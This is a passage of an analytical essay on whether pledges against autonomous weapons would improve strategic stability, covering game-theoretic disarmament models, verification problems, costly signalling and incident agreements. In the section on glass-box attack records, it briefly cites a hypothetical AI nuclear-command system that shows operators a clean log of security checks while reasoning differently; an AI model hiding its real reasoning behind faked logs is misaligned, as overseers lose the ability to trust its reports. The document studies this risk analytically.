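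Under this condition, zero is the least safe level, because a state with one unit beats a state with none whatever the value of *m*. This is the simplest form of the nervous world Schelling described. The condition also suggests that two rivals might be safer if each were allowed a small arsenal than under a total ban.

Cheating on a pledge would be much harder with autonomous weapons than with nuclear ones, because a state that gives up autonomous weapons still has an army to resist them. If each side keeps ordinary forces worth 100 units and an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's strength, a cheat must secretly build swarms worth 50 units before the other side responds, rather than going from zero weapons to one. Nobody knows how many drones that would take, but the number would be small only if swarms were far more effective than the forces they faced.

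Within months, Bollfrass (2009), who worked on a disarmament project at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, replied in *Freezer Burn, Part II* that Schelling overrated a handful of bombs. Following the writer Ward Wilson, he argued that destroying cities has never won a war. The American Civil War, for example, ended only when the Confederate armies were trapped, not when Sherman burned Atlanta. He thought governments would disarm only if they accepted this, and only after improving their relations, above all those between the United States and Russia. They would also have set up a way to punish any violation swiftly with conventional forces, so a government with a plan to rearm would weigh the consequences before using it.

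Only part of this reply applies to autonomous weapons. Nuclear warheads are poor at defeating armies, but swarms are built to defeat them, so a state that cheats may gain more from a swarm than from a few bombs. Bollfrass assumed that rivals would reach a settlement before abolishing nuclear weapons, but they could sign a pledge on drones without one, and might do so because they distrust each other. His point about enforcement carries over better. A state that breaks a pledge on swarms would still face the other side's tanks, aircraft and perhaps nuclear weapons, which is a good reason to doubt that a short lead would be decisive between great powers.

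Schelling himself suggested that disarmed states could deter each other by making it known that they would answer any sign of rearmament in kind. This shortens *S*, the time the victim needs to respond, but not *D*, so it deters only a cheat who expects the other side to notice. He also suggested that rivals in a crisis could agree to rearm together, up to a small deterrent force on each side, under the same inspectors who had supervised disarmament. He said this "might, just might" work.

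Schelling was equally wary of partial measures that would keep nuclear weapons but make them slower to use, such as storing warheads away from their missiles. An attacker could then disable a missile by destroying it, its warhead, or the means of bringing them together. Inspections would also reveal where the warheads were stored. A ban on deploying autonomous weapons would have the same weakness if it let states keep them in warehouses. The drones would sit in a few known buildings, where they would be easier to target than if they were spread among units in the field. Moving them out in a crisis would look like preparation for an attack, and Schelling recalls that Cold War strategists came to want as little mobilization in a crisis as possible.

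### Disarming through a zone of war

Two rivals might disarm together, with neither cheating, and still end up at war. *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (Intriligator and Brito, 1984) reaches this result with a model of a missile war between two nuclear states. Much of the model had appeared ten years earlier in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974).

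Each country starts with a stock of missiles and decides, moment by moment, how fast to fire and whether to aim at the enemy's missiles or its cities. Its stock shrinks as it fires missiles and as enemy missiles destroy some of the rest. Its casualties grow with the number of enemy missiles aimed at its cities. Under these rules, the best plan is to target the enemy's missiles first and its cities later. The 1974 version added flight time, which lets a country launch before the incoming warheads land, and uncertainty about which silos are already empty. The longer a war lasts, the more likely a warhead aimed at a silo is to hit an empty one.

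A simplified calculation shows why disarmament might be dangerous in such a war. Suppose each side has *M* missiles, and an attacker fires all of them at the other side's silos. Each destroys half a missile on average, as in the earlier example, where destroying a silo for certain took two warheads. The victim then fires its remaining *M*/2 missiles at the attacker's cities. Suppose too that a government would accept the damage from fewer than 40 missiles to cripple its rival, but not from 40 or more. Retaliation then deters an attack only if *M*/2 is at least 40, which means each side needs at least 80 missiles.

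Two states with 100 missiles each are safe, because 50 would survive an attack. If they disarm in step, they remain safe down to 80 each. Below that, either could attack and accept the retaliation, and each knows the other could too. The danger ends only when they have too few missiles for an attack to achieve anything. An arms race moves them the other way, from danger towards safety. This matches Intriligator and Brito's conclusion that both arms races and disarmament races can end in war or in peace, depending on how many weapons the two sides start and finish with.

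They also applied the model to a race in quality and found that such a race can promote crisis instability. In the simplified version, if better guidance lets each missile destroy 0.9 of a missile instead of 0.5, only a tenth of the victim's force survives, and each side needs 400 missiles to deter the other instead of 80. If each missile destroys one or more, as a missile with several accurate warheads can, equal forces of any size are not enough to deter. Large arsenals give some protection. With 100 missiles each, the two sides can still deter each other until a missile destroys more than 0.6 of another, and with 200 each, until it destroys more than 0.8. On similar grounds, Intriligator and Brito concluded that the growth of the American and Soviet arsenals in the 1960s and 1970s had reduced the chance of war and protected both sides against improvements in weapons.

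This part of their work favours a pledge on autonomous weapons. Autonomy mainly improves the quality of weapons, by making a given drone or missile better at finding and destroying the other side's forces. Two states that renounced it and kept their other weapons would hold down the figure that rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, without reducing *M*. The argument that disarmament leads through a zone of war applies to a pledge only if autonomous weapons supply much of a state's strength. That could be true of a small country that relies on masses of cheap drones to hold off a larger army. For that country, giving them up would be closer to cutting *M*.

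The result is also fragile. Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, objected that it rested on questionable assumptions about when a government would attack, what would deter it, and what a nuclear war would be like. Mayer built two sets of alternative models, and most of them suggested that arms races were unlikely to produce a stable peace. Mutual disarmament to moderate levels did not raise the chance of war and might well lower it. Near-complete disarmament was still hazardous if security meant being able to retaliate severely against an attacker. In at least one model, mutual deterrence might not be possible at any level of arms.

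The result of the simplified calculation depends heavily on how many missiles a government must expect to land on its cities before it is deterred. If five are enough, the dangerous zone begins below 10 missiles on each side, rather than below 80 as it does with a threshold of 40. Schelling's freezer and Mayer's moderate levels are then compatible, because the danger is concentrated at very low numbers of missiles. The threshold of 40 is a guess about what leaders would tolerate, and few leaders have seemed willing to lose 39 cities.

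Intriligator and Brito (1986) replied in *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model* that the results of a theoretical model depend entirely on its assumptions. That is fair, but readers may still prefer Mayer's assumptions. Intriligator and Brito's (1987) book chapter, which has the same title as their 1984 article, covers only nuclear war between two powers. Their work does not show that conventional swarms would behave like missiles aimed at silos and cities.

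Both sides in this dispute reason from the military balance, as do most supporters of pledges. Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote in 1961 that the nature of present military technology and expectations was a main determinant of the likelihood of war. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* argues that the thinking of Schelling and others about surprise attack and arms races was often misguided because it rested on a simplistic reading of history. If that is right, a pledge matters less in either direction than these models imply, and what the rivals disagree about matters more.

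### Why a middling advantage for the attacker may be the worst

A pledge could also leave states worse off without making war more frequent. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, models two identical states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. In the model, the states' welfare, meaning the value of everything they can expect to receive over time, is highest when defence has a large advantage, lower when attack has a large advantage, and lowest somewhere between. A step that makes attack harder can therefore reduce welfare if attack starts with a large advantage, though supporters of pledges usually assume that any such step is an improvement.

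When defence is strong, a small army deters attack, so peace is cheap. As attack becomes easier, each state must spend more on arms to keep the peace, which leaves it less to consume or invest. Past some point deterrence fails and war is the only outcome. But if attack becomes easier still, wars become smaller and shorter. The outcome then depends almost entirely on who attacks, so a slightly larger army helps less and states spend less on arms. A war is also more likely to end in one decisive campaign than in stalemate. Extra arms are most valuable when attack and defence are evenly matched, so states then arm most heavily and fight the longest wars.

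In this model, the cost of arming in peacetime is a reason for war, because a winner no longer needs an army. Suppose each state has an annual income of 1 and discounts the future by a tenth a year. The two are in dispute over something worth 0.4 a year, which they share equally while at peace. The loser's territory would be worth 0.5 a year to the winner, and war would cost 0.3 a year. By the formulas of the simplest version of the model, a state that spends a fifth of its income on arms gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 63 per cent. If it spends two-fifths, a chance above 51 per cent is enough. Fearon had similarly found that two states may fight at the outset if building up to a safe level of arms would cost too much.

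A pledge lowers the cost of peace if it prevents an arms race in autonomous swarms. But if autonomous weapons would have let a state defend itself cheaply, and it must now pay for soldiers and manned aircraft to do the same job, the pledge raises the cost of peace and makes war slightly more tempting.

The U-shape implies that a partial pledge could make wars less likely but longer and more destructive. This might happen if swarms would give an attacker an overwhelming advantage and the pledge, say by covering only large swarms, reduced it to a modest one. During Japan's warring-states period, for example, from about 1467 to 1600, warlords could seldom hold what they conquered, and civil war lasted for more than a century. It ended when three successive leaders used new technology and organization to unite the country. China's warring states fought from 475 BC until the ruler of Qin, helped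 by better siege methods, conquered the others in nine years.

This is a weak argument against pledges on autonomous weapons. The benefit at the far end of the curve comes from one state absorbing the other and then having nobody left to arm against. The absorbed state gets nothing, and two nuclear powers could hardly reach that end without catastrophe. On the narrower question of how likely war is, Bressler and colleagues agree with the conventional view that making attack easier moves states from peace towards war.

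They also urge caution about the result, because governments have often overestimated how easily an attack would succeed. Austria-Hungary expected a quick victory over Serbia in 1914, as North Korea did over South Korea in 1950 and Iraq over Iran in 1980, and each ended up in a long war of attrition. A government that expected its swarms to win in a week could make the same mistake.

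## The case that a pledge nobody can check changes little

Sceptics doubt that an unverifiable pledge would do much to make governments less afraid, as supporters expect, or to leave them exposed, as critics expect. A government that cannot check whether its rival is keeping a pledge has to plan for the chance that it isn't. It therefore goes on developing autonomous weapons, or keeps them almost ready, and expects the rival to do the same. After signing, each government still faces the weapons it feared before and thinks an attack is just as likely.

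### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it. A government that intends to keep a pledge and one that intends to break it would both be happy to sign, so a rival learns almost nothing about a government's intentions from its signature. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, defines a *costly signal* as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if the sender fails to keep its word.

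*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways of sending a costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive upfront, such as mobilizing troops, or they can tie their own hands by arranging to suffer later if they back out. The usual penalty is an *audience cost*, the anger of voters who heard the promise. Tying one's hands was Schelling's idea. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts that he proposed it in the 1950s to make American threats of war over distant interests believable. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek) adds instalment costs, which a state incurs later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs at once but can recover by following through.

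Suppose a government would gain 10 by breaking its pledge. If it pays its drone makers 3 in compensation when it signs, it would still gain 10 by breaking the pledge, because that money is already spent. Paying them 1 every year, whether or not it keeps the pledge, makes no difference either. If breaking the pledge would also damage its reputation by 3, the gain falls to 7, and the damage would have to exceed 10 to deter it. A deposit of 3 that the government gets back only if it keeps the pledge has the same effect. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost could make a signal more credible when they were high, and reducible costs, such as the deposit, could do so even when they were low.

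### How a leading power might make restraint believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies these ideas to the danger of a preventive war over AI. Some people expect the United States to develop AI so far ahead of its rivals' that it could dictate terms to them. Patell and Guest are not sure such dominance is possible, but a rival that believed in it might attack before the United States achieved it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince the rival that it would not use its new power to threaten the rival's survival. That promise differs from a pledge not to build autonomous weapons, because the United States would keep the AI and give up one use of it.

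A rival that is certain America will become dominant is the hardest to reassure. Penalties that would restrain the United States today might look trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Its intentions can also change, because presidents leave office and power may corrupt the ones who stay. Sunk and instalment costs hardly help, since an aggressive government would accept them too, having even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid a war while it is still building its advantage. Public promises help a little more, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if they profited from it. Foreign governments punish one another mainly in later dealings, which a dominant power might no longer need.

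Patell and Guest therefore consider material penalties and physical limits, which they admit are speculative. The United States could keep AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could also build "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and an aggressive United States might take them back by force. The rival would also have to be sure that no other powerful systems existed outside the arrangement.

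The US Congress could insist on a say before any first strike, which would make it harder for a president to break a pledge. But one bill that never passed defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is likely to last, more than a week. A strike by autonomous weapons might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours. The Pentagon could also write restraint into its directive on autonomous weapons, but rivals might take the change as a sign that America had a new capability to restrain.

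All this would do little to reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain dominance and abuse it, but Patell and Guest's better argument is that rivals are seldom certain. A rival may doubt that dominance is possible, that the United States will reach it, or that the United States would abuse it, and it may expect to catch up in a few years. Restraint then only has to lower its fear below the point at which it would attack. In the earlier example of a temporary pledge, the armed rival preferred to attack at once if it put the chance of being struck later above about 0.28. Lowering a government's estimate from 0.35 to below that point is much easier than persuading it that the chance is zero.

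A state would gain much less by breaking a pledge not to develop autonomous weapons than by achieving world dominance, so an ordinary penalty is more likely to outweigh the gain. But audiences can punish only the breaches they notice, and a software change in a hangar is much easier to miss than a surprise attack on another country.

### When a promise holds without inspections

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) model how likely detection has to be for an arms agreement to hold. They start by asking why rivals arm at all, when they could in principle divide whatever they dispute in the same way without paying for the arms. The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on its armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating is only half the explanation, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

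In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states divide something valuable between them in each of a long series of rounds. One, the arming state, can try to build a new weapon in secret. The other, the watching state, can offer it a share or do something costly, such as going to war, imposing sanctions or building weapons of its own. If an attempt to arm succeeds, both sides know at once, and the watching state must offer more to avoid a fight. If it fails, the arming state can try again, but the watching state may find out about the attempt. Under a deal, the arming state does not arm and gets a better share in return. The deal ends if the watching state catches it cheating. Coe and Vaynman assume that the arming state would arm without a deal, since otherwise there would be nothing to negotiate.

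Without inspections, a deal can last only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ −*k* + *δλG*

where:

- *δ* is the value today of something that will be worth 1 in the next round;
- *λ* is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds;
- *τ* is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, using only its own satellites, spies and intercepts;
- *S* is what the deal saves the two states together, compared with what happens if it collapses;
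- *k* is what a round of arming costs;
- *G* is what the arming state gains from being newly armed, compared with its position if the deal collapses while it is still unarmed.

The left-hand side is the likely penalty for cheating, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the likely gain minus the cost. A state that cheats loses its reward if it succeeds, because everyone then knows, or if it fails and the watching state notices. *S* is the largest reward it can lose, because the watching state would be better off without the deal if it offered more.

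Coe and Vaynman give no figures, so these are invented. The thing in dispute is worth 1 a round, and *δ* is 0.95, which makes it worth 20 in all. A war would leave the watching state with 14 and the arming state with 4, and destroy the other 2, which is *S*. With the new weapon, the arming state would get 10 from a war instead of 4, so *G* is 6. A round of arming costs 0.1 and has a 0.1 chance of success.

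The temptation is then −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.47. If *τ*, the chance of detection per round, is 0.3, the penalty is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) × 2, or 0.70. This is larger than the temptation, so the deal holds. If *τ* is 0.02, the penalty is 0.22 and the deal fails. The break-even value of *τ* is about 0.16. A state that cheated every round would finish its weapon before anyone caught it 27 per cent of the time if *τ* is 0.3, and 85 per cent if *τ* is 0.02.

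Detection is not the only thing that matters, as two further cases show:

| | Penalty | Temptation | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.47 | holds |
| Detection 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.47 | fails |
| Detection 0.3, arming twice as likely to succeed (*λ* = 0.2) | 0.84 | 1.04 | fails |
| Detection 0.02, half the gain (*G* = 3) | 0.22 | 0.19 | holds |

The last row fits Coe and Vaynman's remark that limiting an experienced nuclear state to a hundred warheads requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden warheads matter less when the other side already has a hundred. A small allowance of autonomous weapons might therefore be easier to sustain than a total ban, and safer if one side cheats.

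In the model, the watching state may miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. Real intelligence services do raise false alarms, so two governments could abandon a deal that both were keeping because each suspected the other of hiding autonomous weapons.

### Why inspections do not always rescue the deal

If a detection chance of 0.02 is too low, the obvious remedy is to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that this would always work if inspectors could learn only whether the state was arming. The chance of detection could then rise as far as necessary and would never need to reach certainty.

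Inspectors who visit a base to look for forbidden weapons also see its defences, its layout and the state of everything else there. An inspection that proves compliance may also reveal secrets that make the inspected state easier to defeat, a problem Coe and Vaynman call the *transparency–security trade-off*.

Suppose inspections would let the watching state get 15 from a war instead of 14, and leave the inspected state with 3.5 instead of 4. The deal now saves only 1.5, and a successful weapon would gain the inspected state 6.5. The rate of detection therefore has to reach about 0.29 a round, up from 0.16. If inspections raised the watching state's prospects in a war to 16, no rate of detection would be high enough. The watching state would then accept no less than 16 from a deal, leaving at most 4 for the inspected state, which would do slightly better by expelling the inspectors and starting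 to build the weapon.

Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm the suspension from outside. It had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and investigators found other hidden work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in a family dispute. Saddam obstructed the most intrusive inspections because he believed the Americans would use what they learned to help overthrow him. Without those inspections, nobody could reassure Washington, and Coe and Vaynman count this among the causes of the 2003 invasion. Iraq's earlier deceptions had also made it hard to trust, so the trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting the regime was probably not the only cause.

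The trade-off is mildest for things that are large, slow to make and unlike anything civilian. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships with cyber weapons. They also contrast producing uranium or plutonium for bombs, which takes a few big plants, with building the bomb itself, which is small-scale work and easy to disguise. The trade-off is also milder for a country with a free press and civilian-owned factories, which has fewer secrets to lose than one whose army also protects the regime. A pledge between a democracy and an autocracy may therefore fail because inspections would reveal too much about the autocracy, even if it has kept its word.

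### The same drone with and without a human

For an inspector, autonomy is much more like a cyber weapon than a warship. Altmann and Sauer suggest that it might amount to a checkbox on an operator's screen. Nuclear inspectors have had something to measure. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles, one forbidden Soviet missile looked the same from the outside as a permitted one, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who recount this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, see no comparable measurement for AI.

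To check a pledge, inspectors would have to read the weapons' software. Altmann and Sauer think no state would let them, since an enemy could learn from the code how a drone evades and attacks, and so how to beat it. A clean result would also prove little, because the army could change the software back minutes after the inspectors left.

This speed also undermines the model's assumption that each round is short enough for the watching state to react before the cheat has armed much. Suppose a software change had an even chance of giving the cheat its new weapon before anyone could respond. With the other figures unchanged, the temptation would be 2.75 and the largest possible penalty 1.90, so the deal would fail even if detection were certain.

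Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, give some reason to think a pledge could be checked. Effective autonomous weapons would probably need long development and testing while operating without human control, and a state would struggle to hide large-scale tests. That seems right for a swarm meant to defeat another army. An army could do much of the work in simulation, but few generals would rely in a war on software that had never been tested in flight.

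Negotiators could avoid the verification problem by banning all armed vehicles without a crew. Inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings, and check whether there is room for a pilot. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, would prefer such a ban for verification but thinks it is too late, because around 40 countries already had armed drones and would not give them up soon.

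Another possibility is to build the check into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses adding tamper-resistant devices to AI chips so that a state could give assurances about how its drones make decisions. The state could stop the verification at any time and break its pledge, but the arrangement might still last if both sides wanted the assurance and each could respond in kind when the other withdrew it. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may need several years of development.

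### What a record of each attack could prove

Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013 to stop asking what a weapon could do and to check what it had done. The treaty would require a human to control each attack, and armed forces would keep a sealed record of it. As Altmann describes it, the scheme would work like this:

1. During an attack, a "black box" at the operator's console records what was on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. Another on the drone records when it fired.
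2. A computer turns each recording into a short code called a *hash*. Changing a single bit of the recording would change the code, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from it.
3. A "glass box", so called because its design is open to everyone, stores the code with the time. The console sends its code to a second glass box on the drone.
4. An international organization collects the codes, but the army keeps the recordings.
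5. Months later, when the details no longer help an enemy, the organization asks for some of the recordings, either at random or because of a complaint. It computes the codes again and compares them with the ones it holds.

This is a clever way around the trade-off between transparency and security, because the codes would be useless to a spy. If they matched, they would prove that nobody had altered the recording since the attack and show that the console had been in contact with the drone. The times would show whether a command went out before the drone fired.

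The codes would not prove that the recording was honest, since they would protect a staged scene as well as a real one. Fujimoto and Benz imagine an AI system for nuclear command that shows its operators a perfect log of security checks while it reasons quite differently. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove who gave a command. The video would look much the same whether an officer had studied the target for five minutes or approved the software's choice in ten seconds.

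A state could also attack with drones that it had never registered. Inspectors would then need other clues that the drones were autonomous. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human, or a swarm that splits into more groups than any plausible number of operators could control. Witnesses and online videos might also help. Even a partial system would improve on the present. Anews reports that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

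For strategic stability, the main weakness of glass boxes is timing. They would record attacks, so in peacetime a government worried about a surprise attack next week would learn nothing from them about whether its rival's drones could fight on their own. Glass boxes would be much more useful for checking a promise about use than one about development, and even then the answer would come months after the attack. Altmann says the scheme still needs development and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat.

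### What an unchecked promise can still do

The sceptics' argument seems too sweeping, because states often make pledges that nobody can check. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms-control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures.

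A sceptic can answer that armies lose little by giving up weapons such as expanding bullets. In the example above, if *G* were 1 instead of 6, the temptation would fall just below zero and the promise would hold even without detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the opposite case: the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and states have notoriously violated it. Autonomous weapons would probably tempt governments more than expanding bullets do, and the more decisive they prove in battle, the less a norm will restrain anyone.

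Domestic law can also back a pledge. Gubrud and Altmann want each state to pass laws that punish work on autonomous weapons and oblige soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part and to report violations. Such laws would make cheating harder to hide and more expensive. In the example where detection was only 0.02, suppose that whistleblowers raised it to 0.1 and that hiding the work from prosecutors raised the cost of a round from 0.1 to 0.3. The penalty would be 0.36 and the temptation 0.27, so the deal would hold, although neither change would be enough alone. This depends on courts and a press that a government cannot silence, and on a rival that trusts them, so a closed state could pass the same law without reassuring anyone abroad.

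Governments can also volunteer evidence. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, call this "demonstrative verification", in which a state proves its compliance to an international audience using a detailed protocol, open data and perhaps independent observers. Altmann suggests a similar confidence-building measure for glass boxes before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes. The state decides how much to reveal, which eases the trade-off, but it can also reveal only the attacks that make it look good. Having the intermediary select attacks at random would largely prevent that among registered drones, but wouldn't help with drones missing from the register.

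## The case for limiting how autonomous weapons are used, not whether they are developed

Outsiders cannot read a drone's software from a distance, but they can see where it flies and whether it shoots. Some analysts therefore want governments to agree on how autonomous weapons behave, not on who may build them. Horowitz and another defence analyst, Paul Scharre, proposed rules of this kind in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They presented their proposals as ideas to examine, not as a programme, and thought arms control for military AI was worth exploring separately.

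On this view, where and how a weapon operates matters more than who owns it. A drone swarm in a hangar far from the border will not start a war while it stays there, but one patrolling a disputed strait could fire on a foreign patrol boat, and the boat's government would have to guess whether anyone had ordered the attack. If the swarm had no radio link, its owner could not call it back even after the two governments had agreed to stop fighting. Soldiers who are out of contact can also fight on after a peace agreement. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in 1815 because they had not yet heard that their governments had signed a peace treaty. But soldiers can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". AI has become much better at interpreting such orders since 2021, but a commander cannot check how a drone that is out of contact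 has interpreted one.

### Why insecure states automate more

Horowitz's 2026 article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, applies similar reasoning to nuclear forces. A state that is sure it could retaliate has little reason to hand decisions to software that might fail. A state that expects to lose its missiles or its leaders in a first strike may find the risk worth taking. During the Cold War, for example, the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders. (Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.)

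Suppose that a government in a crisis puts the chance of a disarming attack at 5 per cent. It could let software launch its missiles if its leaders were dead. This would raise its chance of being able to retaliate to 95 per cent, but the government believes there is a 1 per cent risk that the software would start a nuclear war by mistake. If it considers being disarmed as bad as starting such a war, it should automate whenever doing so lowers its risk of being disarmed by more than 1 percentage point. With invented figures for how well it could retaliate without the software:

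| | Chance of retaliating without automation | Fall in the risk of being disarmed | Automates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure state | 90% | 0.25 points | no |
| Vulnerable state | 30% | 3.25 points | yes |
| Vulnerable state whose rival keeps a pledge | 80% | 0.75 points | no |

The pledge in the last row works because it raises the vulnerable state above 75 per cent, where automating is no longer worth the risk. If a pledge raised it only to 60 per cent, the state would still gain 1.75 points by automating, and would do so. So a pledge helps to the extent that it leaves the other side's second-strike forces secure, and a small improvement may not change what the other side does.

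By this test, a promise not to hunt mobile launchers or follow missile submarines with drones is worth more than a ban on autonomous anti-tank weapons. Conventional weapons still matter indirectly because, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, a nuclear state facing defeat by a much stronger conventional force may threaten to use nuclear weapons sooner. Restraint by the stronger side would ease that pressure. But cheap autonomous weapons could also help a weak state defend itself without nuclear weapons, and a pledge that took them away would increase the pressure.

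If Horowitz is right to doubt that drones could disarm a submarine fleet, a state would give up very little by promising not to try. By the sceptics' logic, the promise would therefore do very little to reassure other states.

### When trust runs ahead of the technology

Secure forces are not enough if officials misjudge the software. In the example, even the secure state would automate if officials believed the risk of an accidental war was one in a thousand. And if the true risk was 4 per cent, the vulnerable state would be wrong to automate, since the software would add more danger than it removed.

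Horowitz expects trust in a military technology to go through three stages. At first people trust it more than it deserves. Then, often after accidents, they trust it less than it deserves, though it keeps improving. Eventually, with experience, their trust matches its performance. He thinks the first stage is the most dangerous for strategic stability. In one set of experiments he cites, people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid had not flagged and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Too little trust also does harm. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to better breech-loading and repeating rifles, which probably hurt their army's performance.

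The best-known example of healthy distrust is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on watch in 1983 when a satellite warning system reported five American missiles. Horowitz and colleagues recount that the system gave the warning its highest level of confidence. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even and correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that an officer who had watched an AI system perform well for years would believe its warning.

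The three stages are a plausible pattern that has not been shown to hold. Horowitz says it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. He also thinks faster progress in AI might make accidents rarer and let operators gain confidence sooner, but would also make launchers and submarines easier to track.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy mainly addresses misplaced trust. The United States launched it in February 2023, while Horowitz was working at the Pentagon. Its sixty endorsers say they will test military AI throughout its working life, train people to understand its limits, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China is pursuing a different course, and responded in October 2023 with its own Global AI Initiative, according to Lawfare, an American site on law and security.

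CNAS acknowledges that if a rival learns to test its drones properly, it will have better drones as well as fewer accidents. Governments have to decide whether they are more worried about a rival's accidents or its better drones.

### Keeping a human in the decision

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The statement addresses the danger that a machine's error could lead directly to a nuclear launch, but it leaves both countries free to use AI in early warning, where humans might still launch in response to a false alarm.

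At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi widened the commitment, agreeing that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has said how it would monitor the understanding or what counts as a major operation. The definition matters because a drone boat firing on a patrol boat is not a major operation, but Horowitz and Scharre fear that this kind of incident could grow into one.

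Human involvement is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The American Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had the final say over whether to fire, but Horowitz and colleagues report that army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

The states with the most reason to automate a nuclear launch have the least reason to promise not to. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that might be tempted. CNAS points out that automatic retaliation can even make such a state less likely to launch on an ambiguous warning, because its leaders know that their forces will respond even if they are killed. A promise of human control is easiest to get from the United States, which needs automation least. The promise would do more good in a state that is tempted to automate, but that state would first have to feel safe enough to make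 it.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other at close quarters. The two governments began negotiating in 1967 and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, gave the navies ways to tell each other about nearby ships and submarines, and set up regular consultations, without limiting the size of either navy.

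CNAS refers to the "perceived success" of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, while Horowitz says it reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly". "Mildly" is probably fair, because the US and Soviet navies did not fight each other before or after the agreement, and nobody can know how many wars collisions would otherwise have started.

Similar agreements between the United States and China have a poorer record. The two countries signed agreements on maritime safety in 1998 and on air and sea encounters in 2014, but incidents continued. After a confrontation over an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2009) judged the 1998 agreement "evidently inadequate" and called for one like the American agreement with Russia.

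Even that agreement has a gap concerning drones. On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. Shugart (2024) argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* that these actions would have broken the agreement if the American aircraft had been crewed.

Horowitz and Scharre propose an autonomous incidents agreement. States would tell one another when they sent autonomous systems into disputed areas, and officers could use a hotline to ask what a drone was doing. This would help with misread intentions by giving a government a quick way to say that an attack was a mistake. The rules would apply to visible behaviour, so other states could see whether a drone followed them without inspecting its code.

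One possible rule is a "shoot-second posture", under which an autonomous system never fires unless someone has fired on it. If both sides kept it, neither side's systems would start a battle on purpose. But the rule would have to specify what counts as being fired on. Software that responds to an apparent launch could still start a battle by mistake, as in Altmann and Sauer's example of a swarm that mistakes sunlight for a rocket flame. Software that waits until something has hit one of its drones would be much safer, though it would give the enemy the first shot.

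Another idea is to mark drones with lights, paint or radio signals that show how autonomous they are. Such signals are easy to fake and misunderstand. Some operators have misunderstood how autonomous their own systems were, so a foreign captain would probably do worse.

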